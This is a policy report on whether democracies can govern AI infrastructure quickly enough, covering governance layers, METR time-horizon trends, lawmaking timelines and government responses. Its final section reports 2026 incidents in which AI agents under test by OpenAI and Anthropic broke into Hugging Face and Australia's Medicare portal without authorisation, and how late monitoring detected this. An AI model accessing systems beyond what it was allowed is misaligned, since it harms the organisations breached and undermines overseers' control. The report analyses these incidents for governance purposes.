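# Can democratic institutions govern transformative AI infrastructure fast enough?

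## What does it mean for democracies to govern AI infrastructure?

AI infrastructure consists of chips, the data centres that house them, the power supply, the cloud services that rent out computing power ("compute"), and frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Private companies own most of it. Governing it means making concrete decisions, such as where to build the next data centre, who may use its compute and on what terms, and who receives the income.

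*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the city council of Boise, Idaho, imposed a moratorium on "mega data centers" within city limits on 10 November 2026, four days after the mayor proposed it. No developer had applied to build one. The moratorium controls where data centers can be built, but it does not affect the profits, and Boise's residents will still use AI models that run on compute elsewhere, under rules that the models' owners set.

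How much this matters depends on how much AI changes the economy and society. Transformative AI would change them about as much as the industrial revolution did. It could lead to a concentrated outcome, in which a few firms, people or officials hold most of the income from AI or most of the control over it. It could also lead to a broadly shared outcome, in which most people gain materially and keep a say in how AI is used. If three companies ran a country and sent everyone a generous monthly cheque, the outcome would still be concentrated, because those companies would hold the control.

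### The layers, and who decides at each

Economists usually describe AI as a stack of layers. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, lists five: compute, infrastructure (data centres and cloud services), data tools, models and applications. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a "five-layer cake" that includes energy, according to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*. When analysing governance, it helps to separate data centres and energy from cloud services, because a town council can refuse a building permit but has no authority over a cloud contract.

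The bottom layer consists of chips, mostly processors that carry out thousands of calculations at once. Nvidia and Microsoft made a private decision about this layer in May 2026, when they announced a laptop chip that can run a fairly large AI model at home. Stanger (2026) points out in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that the software agent on such a laptop may still work under permissions that its vendor wrote and can revise. In a public decision, the United States has required licences since October 2022 for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China.

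Voters have been most active on data centres and power. Gambacorta and Shreeti write in *Unpacking the AI supply chain* that technology companies have even secured their own nuclear power for data centres. Public decisions have mostly concerned whether to allow data centres to be built at all. By 4 November 2026, American voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres that year, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls, according to a Ballotpedia count that Greenwood cites. Elected officials have been more divided. Memphis's council split 6–6 on an 18-month pause, then passed a 135-day pause by 7–5. The council of Aurora, Colorado, rejected a moratorium, as Harford reported in *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'* (2026), and Maine's governor vetoed a statewide one, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation.

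Cloud companies rent compute to organisations that don't own data centres. One developer of frontier models has committed to buy $250 billion of services from a single cloud provider, Stanger writes. Governments have responded by providing compute themselves, through programmes such as the European Union's AI Factories and the US National AI Research Resource (Lovén, 2026, *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*).

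At the model layer, the developer decides who can use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withheld its most capable model from general release and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. A developer can instead publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but it then has little control over who uses it. The US government's decision at this layer was blunt. According to Weyl, Evans and White in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours the company had disabled both for every customer.

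Most people use AI through applications such as chatbots, coding assistants and the feeds on their phones. The makers of these applications decide, for instance, whether users can move months of conversations to a competitor, and Stanger says that users currently cannot. As an example of a public decision, she cites Taiwan's response to the spread of deepfake investment scams in 2024. The digital ministry recruited 447 citizens by text-message lottery to deliberate on what platforms should do. Support for mandatory algorithmic transparency fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the trade-offs, while nearly nine in ten backed a duty to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months Taiwan had an anti-fraud law that made platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements.

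These examples are too few to prove anything, but in them public bodies mostly issue permits, bans and orders, while companies write the everyday terms. Even a permit may be hard to enforce. When Durham County, North Carolina, paused large data centres in August 2026, one commissioner said the county had no enforcement powers over electricity use, according to WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026).

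Geography also limits public decisions. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) mapped 1,246 AI-producing firms in 32 economies and found that most economies specialise in only a few layers of the AI stack. A typical democracy therefore has only part of the stack on its territory.

### Why "cognitive infrastructure"?

Some writers call the whole stack, or its upper layers, cognitive infrastructure, meaning a shared system through which people and institutions get analysis, advice and decisions. Riva (2025), in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, takes the idea from research on ordinary infrastructure, which people notice only when it breaks and which carries standards its users didn't choose. Riva argues that pipes and cables move matter or energy passively, whereas search engines and language models select and rank what people see before they start to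 think about it.

An electricity company can overcharge a household or disconnect it, but it can't decide what the household thinks about. The owner of a widely used AI assistant can change the answers people get, so governing the assistant involves more than price and access. Pramod argues in *Why governing AI means governing cognition* that existing law is inadequate because the EU's data protection rules and AI Act deal with data practices and identifiable harms, and were not designed for systems that shape how people interpret information. Persuasion's *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated* objects to the power of a handful of companies that control this infrastructure without any democratic mandate.

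There are reasons to be careful with the phrase "cognitive infrastructure". Riva applies it to search engines and recommender systems too, so the worry is older than chatbots. His strongest claim, that AI shapes thinking below the level of awareness, is also partly a research programme. He proposes experiments that take AI away from people used to it, to find out what they had come to depend on. And calling something infrastructure doesn't settle who should own it, as disputes over privatised water companies show.

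### Three things "govern" can mean

People who agree that democracies should govern AI often have different goals in mind. One is to prevent harm. For example, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for frontier developers to give the US government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. Boise's moratorium, which is about water, power and noise, is also meant to prevent harm.

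Governing AI infrastructure also means deciding who may use compute and models, at what price, and whether they can leave for a competitor. Safety testing doesn't settle these questions. Stanger makes this point against a proposal by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, for an industry standards body that would test models before release. Users of a model that passed every test could still have no way to take their data elsewhere and no say in the rules.

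The remaining job is distributing the gains. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* treats this as a separate approach, called "democratization of benefits". It can come up at a very small scale. In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure to require voter approval for tax increment financing districts above $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). Such districts use the growth in property tax from a development, such as a data centre, to pay the development's own costs, so the vote was about who gets that money.

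A strict testing regime could prevent harm but also narrow the market. Lovén lists regulation that unintentionally favours large firms among the causes of concentration. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, would first ask whether a democratic public wants AI that matches people at every cognitive task. They think a few people at a few companies are currently deciding this for everyone.

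### What makes an institution democratic

Democratic coordination means making collective decisions that bind firms and agencies through elected, accountable institutions. It requires elections that can remove the people in charge, courts that can overturn their actions, and agencies that answer for how they use delegated power. Delegated power is authority that a legislature gives another body to make or update detailed rules within set limits. People affected by a decision also need some way to take part between elections.

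The standard is about how people decide, so Aurora's council meets it even though residents called out "shame" at the result. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 to rule on content decisions, does not meet the standard. Stanger writes that in January 2025 Meta dropped fact-checking and rewrote its speech rules without consulting the board, and that nobody could vote Meta out.

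The executive order of June 2026 is a harder case. An elected president signed it, but the process for deciding which models it covers is classified. Officials showed the detailed framework privately to a handful of companies and do not plan to publish it. Voters can't judge the rules without seeing them, so the arrangement does badly on accountability.

Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control because a company that invites the public's views still decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. Small groups of citizens who deliberate on behalf of everyone, such as Taiwan's panel of 447, face a different criticism. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that enthusiasm for them rests on a wish to have democracy without politics. This report counts Taiwan's panel as part of a democratic process because a law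 followed from it.

### The argument in four premises

The case for urgency about all this runs as follows.

1. Without public coordination, the income from AI and the control over its infrastructure concentrate in a few hands.
2. Sharing them widely takes democratic coordination, and that coordination has to last.
3. Three things weaken democratic institutions: regulatory capture (the steering of public rules towards a regulated industry's interest and away from the public's), short-termism (too little weight on costs and benefits that fall after the next election or reporting period) and fragmentation (the division of authority over one matter among many bodies that need not agree).
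4. The time to act is short.

If all four premises hold, concentration is likely, because it happens without anyone's effort, while preventing it takes years of work by institutions that are bad at such work. But the argument depends on every premise. If markets spread the gains on their own, the failings of legislatures matter much less. If countries have thirty years to act rather than five, they can repair their institutions first.

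Lovén argues most plainly that AI tends toward concentration, calling it the default path of the model market because of the cost of training, the pull of existing data and the clustering of talent. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* agrees, contrasting AI, which concentrates intelligence at the core, with the internet, which spread it to the edges. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an extreme version in which concentration breaks democratic institutions, but he presents it as a tail risk. But Gambacorta and Shreeti call the model layer more contestable than chips or cloud, with over 300 models on offer, though they add that only a handful of firms produce them. Frost and colleagues describe fierce competition among the tech giants. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review attributes the industry's shape to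 strategic convergence and not at all to efficiency, which would mean that companies chose it and could choose otherwise. The concentration premise would gain support if the same firms kept or widened their hold as the technology matured and their owners took a growing share of income. Successful newcomers, open-weight models close behind the best closed ones, and price cuts that pass the gains on to users would count against it.

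The claim about lasting coordination rests mostly on history. Weyl and colleagues argue that industrialisation and electrification took decades of deliberate investment in institutions, which they treat as a precondition of success. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for a single process that binds all AI companies, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* has the same goal but relies much more on how AI companies structure and govern themselves, so its remedy need not come wholly from the state. Cases in which living standards rose broadly only after unions, taxes or public services arrived, and slipped when these weakened, would support the premise. A case in which competition alone raised living standards broadly would count against it, as would a one-off settlement that lasted without upkeep.

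Few people would deny that democracies suffer from capture, short-termism and fragmentation, but they disagree about how badly democracies suffer compared with alternatives such as companies, which face short-term pressure from quarterly results. Lovén expects fragmentation as the default response to AI and cites the EU's AI Act, a patchwork of American state laws and China's separate regime. Rules that moved towards the industry's position and away from the public's, with a traceable link to lobbying, would be better evidence of capture than lobbying budgets, which would not show it on their own. Short-termism can be assessed by comparing policies abandoned after elections with commitments that last through several governments. Fragmentation is harmful if firms play one authority off against another, but much less so if the authorities copy each other's rules. Preemption, in which a national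 law or order overrides the laws of states within a federation, could reduce fragmentation or leave a regulatory gap.

The sharpest disagreement is about timing. Stanger believes that what the companies build in the next few years will still be in place for their users' grandchildren, and Collective Intelligence Project writers consider the next decade decisive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when the models improve quickly. Even Weyl and colleagues, who want action now, cite economic research finding that general-purpose technologies create broad value only after heavy investment in skills and reorganisation. Lovén puts the compute problem on a two-decade timescale.

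Better test scores would not refute the view that AI adoption will be slow. One common measure is a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Time horizons could keep growing quickly even if adoption is slow. Stronger evidence against the view would be rapid change in how firms work, with matching effects on output and jobs. But slow adoption would not by itself show that governments have plenty of time. Companies sign contracts and build data centres well before most of the economy has learned to use AI, so the pacing problem, the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs, could arise early. The most important evidence is therefore whether a government that waits ten years can still change who owns the infrastructure and on what terms people use it, and at what cost.

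## How fast does AI change, and how long does lawmaking take?

The premise that time is short rests on comparing how quickly AI models improve with how quickly legislatures and agencies can write rules for them. Larry Downes, a writer on technology and business, gave the comparison its usual form in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), arguing that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Gary Marchant, a law professor, and his co-editors called this mismatch the pacing problem in a 2011 book. Marchant partly blamed the law, because many statutes assume the technology that existed when they passed and because legislatures, agencies and courts were getting slower. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) cites Marchant's work on biotechnology, where regulators facing rapid advances in DNA processing had to apply outdated statutes or improvise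 through guidance documents.

David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can change its course cheaply but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British Royal Commission worried most about the dust that cars threw up from unsealed roads. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, which it calls the evidence dilemma: acting early may entrench ineffective policies, and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

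The pacing problem compounds the Collingridge dilemma, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) says, but solving one would not solve the other. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still have to legislate before it knew what to prevent. Faster lawmaking could make the dilemma worse if it left less time to gather evidence.

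### How quickly models improve

The best-known time horizons come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of completing a task from how long the task takes a skilled person. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024.

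In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend in time horizons. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024 (METR, 2026). The leading model also changes often. Among the models METR re-tested, the longest horizon passed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, then to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, between February and November 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled GPT-5.2's score just two months after GPT-5.2 was released. If a regulator spends a year studying the leading model, newer models will probably have overtaken it by the time the study is finished.

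The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Nor can the model necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, so someone who knows the work would often be faster. For tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only 5 of 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

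The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut one GPT-4 version's by 57%, which made progress since 2023 look faster. METR corrected another modelling mistake in March. The current tasks are also nearly too easy to measure the best models. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so Lee doubts that anyone can say whether the recent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact. METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

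Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent August to October inside Anthropic, with access to internal data. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that share very uncertain. Outsiders can't check much of this because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

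Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks, and that models can handle only far shorter stretches of it. He writes that the length of task models could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict, though that is only five months at one company. METR also warns that the index behind its Anthropic estimate covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress on tidy tasks is fast and may be speeding up, while progress on ordinary office work looks slower. The pace that matters to lawmakers depends on the law. Finding flaws in software is a fairly tidy task, so they have less time to write a cybersecurity rule than a rule about office jobs.

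### How long laws take

The EU's AI Act, the broadest AI law that democracies have passed, took a little over 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, with no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the draft was still under negotiation. Negotiators added rules for these models and reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Even so, one expert surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) said that many people considered it rushed and premature.

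The EU AI Act's rules began to apply in stages after it entered into force. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties only on 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act.

The duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

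American agencies write most of the country's detailed rules, and they are slow too. An agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them and issues a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office examined 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it found that workplace safety standards took more than seven years on average.

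Dickinson attributes such delays to what administrative lawyers call ossification. Requirements for cost-benefit analysis, White House review and judicial scrutiny have accumulated, and agency lawyers write each rule in anticipation of a lawsuit. But Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, who studied four decades of Interior Department rules, found little evidence that ossification was a serious or widespread problem. Four years is also better read as an ordinary time for a substantial rule than as an average for all rules, because the 16 rules in the 2009 review were not a random sample.

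Legislatures can also act very quickly. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to rescue the banks. The House rejected the first bill, share prices plunged, and the president signed a revised version on 3 October, 13 days after the request. The CARES Act, which provided about $2 trillion in pandemic relief, took eight days in March 2020 and passed the Senate 96 to 0.

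Congress passed both laws in response to an emergency that hardly anyone could deny, and both mainly authorized spending, much of it through existing agencies and banks. The bank rescue also gave the Treasury wide discretion. Within two weeks of the signing, the department had switched from its original plan of buying bad mortgage assets to buying shares in banks. Changing the rules for banks took much longer. Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and agencies were still writing its regulations years later. A law that sets up licensing, testing or access rights for AI would resemble Dodd–Frank more than the bank rescue.

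### Counting doublings

Over the 39 months the AI Act took, a horizon that doubles every seven months would double 5.6 times and grow about 47-fold, from one hour to roughly a week of full-time work. A horizon that doubles every four months would double 9.75 times and grow a little under 900-fold, from one hour to about five months of full-time work.

| Process | Duration | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 4 months |
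|---|---|---|---|
| CARES Act, introduction to signature | 8 days | 1.03-fold | 1.05-fold |
| 2008 bank rescue, request to signature | 13 days | 1.04-fold | 1.08-fold |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 47-fold | 861-fold |
| Average US rule in the 2009 review | 48 months | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |
| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 63 months | 512-fold | about 55,000-fold |

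The results depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's estimate is 196 days, or about six and a half months, and using it instead of seven months raises the AI Act figure from 47-fold to nearly 70-fold. The four-month column works better as a projection for a law proposed now than as a description of the period when the EU was negotiating, because the faster trend comes from models released since 2024, when the Act's text was largely settled. A law proposed now would enter into force in early 2030 if it took as long as the AI Act, and nobody knows whether horizons will keep doubling until then. METR said in its Anthropic report that it saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but that it had no confidence even in that.

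The calculation covers only the length of software tasks, not social impact. Models that can complete tasks 47 times as long won't necessarily do 47 times as much damage or displace 47 times as many workers.

For laws on who owns data centres, or on what terms cloud companies rent out compute, the relevant timescale may be set by construction schedules and long contracts rather than model doublings. Once the money is spent and customers depend on the service, the more serious problem is Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is hard to change by the time its effects are clear.

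### Does a slow law mean less control?

A doubling in AI capabilities doesn't by itself show that democracies have lost some control over AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains why by defining a gap G as the consequential capabilities of AI systems minus the capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to control them. G widens only when capabilities grow faster than control capacity. Comparing the two would require measuring them on the same scale, and no such scale exists.

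A timing mismatch means that important changes to AI systems arrive at shorter intervals than society needs to assess them and respond. This doesn't always mean a loss of control, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, or a developer may hold back a system until the response is ready. The gap can also widen for some time before it becomes unsafe, though even a constant gap can be unsafe from the start. Sienicki and Sienicki measure nothing, so they can't say which of these situations describes the world in 2026. But their logic is sound, and it shifts attention to whether a restriction already exists and whether anyone has the power to order a delay. If neither is true, slow lawmaking does lead to a loss of control.

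Legislators can allow for rapid change in AI by fixing duties in law and leaving the technical details open. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, a duty that makes sense for any model. It also presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that becomes less useful over time. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve results by using more compute when a model answers, which a threshold for training compute doesn't measure. The Act delegates power to the European Commission to change the threshold without a new statute.

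But when a legislature leaves technical detail to standards bodies, those bodies can fall behind too. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards for high-risk AI systems, and the Commission gave this as a reason for the Omnibus delay.

Dickinson would go further and rely mainly on general law. He distinguishes rules, such as a posted speed limit, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Rules take more work to write, because legislators must decide everything in advance. Standards leave the decision to a court that knows the facts, so they work better when circumstances change. He argues that fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and that new statutes aimed at a technology tend to favour the biggest companies in that field.

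This argument is good for harms that have a victim who can sue, but much weaker for infrastructure. A court applying negligence law can compensate someone an AI system injured, but it can't decide how a country should allocate compute. It also acts after the harm, when Collingridge expected change to be hardest.

In spring and summer 2024, Ojanen and colleagues surveyed European experts using a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that is meant to bring out disagreement rather than settle it. In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps, and nobody thought it unlikely. Most (86%) called this outcome undesirable or very undesirable, and nobody called it desirable.

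The researchers invited 203 people to the panel and heard from 29 across the two rounds, but only 21 or 22 answered these two questions, so each percentage represents about 18 people. Most respondents were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and NGOs, and only two of the 22 in the first round came from industry. Ojanen and colleagues think this mix may have produced more faith in formal regulation than a broader panel would have. The answers are informed opinions about the future, given before the AI Act entered into force, and don't measure how far regulation has fallen behind.

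One panellist disputed the old idea that regulation must lag behind innovation, saying it is not universally true. The panellist cited the EU's data protection law and the AI Act as technology-neutral laws, which regulate uses and effects without singling out a particular technology. On this view, law sets out a society's values and new technologies have to fit them, so a law doesn't become obsolete each time a better model appears.

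The objection is partly right, since a ban on discriminatory hiring applies to software nobody has written yet. But Dickinson recalls that Congress tried technology-neutral drafting in the Copyright Act of 1976, and home video recorders and streaming still led to disputes legislators had not foreseen. Several panellists raised a different problem with the data protection law, that the Commission had enforced it feebly, and Ojanen and colleagues report doubts that chatbots such as ChatGPT comply with it at all.

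In the second round, 61% of the panel rated a technology-neutral definition of AI as important for keeping the AI Act up to date, compared with 78% for updating the Act through implementing and delegated acts and 84% for enough enforcement money and staff. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that a law's durability depends more on political commitment than on clever drafting. The Omnibus supports this conclusion. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it was in force about eight months later. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in roughly a fifth of the time it had needed to create them, although moving a deadline is far simpler than designing a regulatory system.

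## How quickly did governments respond to the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI and Anthropic accessed other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. The organisations included Hugging Face, whose site developers use to store and share code, and Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

The harm in Australia seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach as minor. But the incidents put governments under pressure to respond, so June to December is a test of how fast they can. Politicians disagreed about whether there was an emergency, whereas hardly anyone denied the one in 2008, which is why Congress passed the bank rescue in 13 days.

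### What each institution did

The table gives the date each institution learned of an incident. Where that date isn't public, it gives July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The last column lists work that had begun earlier and so can't count as a response.

| Institution | Learned | Acted | What it did | Binding? | Already under way |
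|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | July | No law by 4 December | Circulated bills and drafts, demanded briefings | No | A frontier-model bill introduced in June |
| White House | July | 29 September, 15 October, 3 December | Signed an accord with six companies, started a task force, set first deadlines | No | Voluntary government access to models before release, under an order of 2 June |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Not public | 14 October | Demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Unclear; the wider probe began in the summer |
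| European Commission | July, with some cases later from the press | 29 August, 6 November | Sent general questions, then questions about the incidents | Yes | Enforcement powers that started on schedule on 2 August |
| UN scientific panel | July | 21 September | Published a brief | No | The panel itself |
| Australia | 10 September | September, 6 October, 10 November | Ordered a review, questioned OpenAI in parliament, accepted 18 recommendations | Not yet; a bill is due in 2027 | An AI office announced earlier in the year |

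Only the FTC and the Commission have taken binding action. So far they have only demanded information and have not ordered any company to change how it tests its models.

The UN panel had no power to order anything. It warned in its brief that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*).

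### Where the time went in Australia

Delay can build up in four stages. The detection stage lasts from the incident until the company knows about it. The disclosure stage then lasts until the company tells a public body, the decision stage until the government chooses a measure, and the enforcement stage until that measure binds someone.

Australia has the best records. On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a senator had requested, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) turned them into a timeline. The agent entered the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in Canberra. The table below uses Australian dates.

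| Stage | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 19 June: the agent enters the portal | 12 August: OpenAI has recorded the incident | 54 |
| Disclosure | 12 August | 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| Decision | 10 September | 10 November: the government accepts the review's recommendations | 61 |
| Enforcement | 10 November | 2027 at the earliest | Still running |

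OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, perhaps earlier, so detection may have taken a little less time and disclosure a little more. Either way, the two stages inside the company took 83 days in total, or 58% of the 144 days between the breach and the government's decision.

OpenAI's share of the elapsed time depends on where the count stops. Albanese's office heard nine days after the email, and OpenAI accounted for 90% of the time up to that point. If Australia's new law took effect on 1 January 2027, which is implausibly early, the company's share of the time up to then would be 42%. The company therefore caused most of the delay in warning Australia, but government's share of the total grows the longer lawmaking takes.

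OpenAI found the breach late because it wasn't looking for it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company discovered it during a review of training incidents, which began after the Hugging Face hack and covered billions of agent runs. The delay in looking explains part of the 54 days, but none of the next 29. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical counterparts. They sent the email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but the company did not formally notify the government until a week later, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties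 on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

The government also lost some time. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and its staff confirmed the vulnerability after the weekend, on 15 September. The review later recommended clearer rules on when agencies must escalate such reports.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which had let it alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If his account is right, the company cut its part of the delay from 83 days to two without any new law. The change was voluntary, so the company could reverse it.

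Detection was also slow elsewhere. OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, according to the UN brief. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found its own incidents by scanning about 141,000 evaluation transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three at first and a fourth later. Without the Hugging Face case, both companies might have taken longer to find the other incidents.

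Australia and several members of Congress favour mandatory incident reporting, but a reporting deadline normally starts only when a company knows about an incident. In the Medicare case, a deadline could have removed most of the 29-day delay in disclosure, but none of the 54-day delay in detection unless the law also required companies to monitor their agents.

The EU's AI Act already obliges OpenAI and Anthropic to report serious incidents, and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that they had. She also said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thinks the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

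The Australian figures come from a single breach, so they can't be treated as a typical response time. They do show that slow government doesn't explain the whole delay, and the New South Wales alert suggests that some of the delay was easy to avoid. Researchers can study only the incidents that companies found and disclosed, which probably makes detection look faster than it is. A breach that the prime minister calls minor is also weak evidence of how a government would react to one that injured people or shut down a hospital.

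### Binding demands under old powers

The Commission could demand answers because its AI Act powers over general-purpose models took effect shortly after OpenAI's disclosure. If the same breach had happened in summer 2025, the Commission could not have used the Act to compel an answer.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's first formal requests to 29 August. One set asked about security, outside testing and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies and asked about copyright and training data, which are unrelated to the incidents. The August requests therefore look at least partly like the planned start of enforcement.

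Reports differ on when the Commission asked about the incidents. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say it did so in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report of 14 October that the requests concerned the incidents, and that the Commission sent them because the companies' voluntary disclosures were insufficient. But Virkkunen said on the record that the earlier requests covered general obligations and that the Commission sent its questions about the incidents on 6 November. Her account is the better evidence because she oversees the office that sent the requests. By 6 November, at least 14 weeks had passed since OpenAI's disclosure.

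The EU's AI Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act applies to models that escape from testing, and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official interpreted it more broadly, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market.

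The companies could challenge that reading in court. Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

In the United States, the FTC relied on general consumer protection law. It sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, and the agency intends to question senior executives under oath.

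The FTC had already launched the probe in the summer. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September that it came amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. The launch could have come before or after OpenAI's disclosure in July, so it is unclear whether the probe began as a response. A lawsuit that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in mid-October may also not have been a response to the incidents. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* links it to concerns about AI safety, but the suit is about ChatGPT's effects on young people and mental health.

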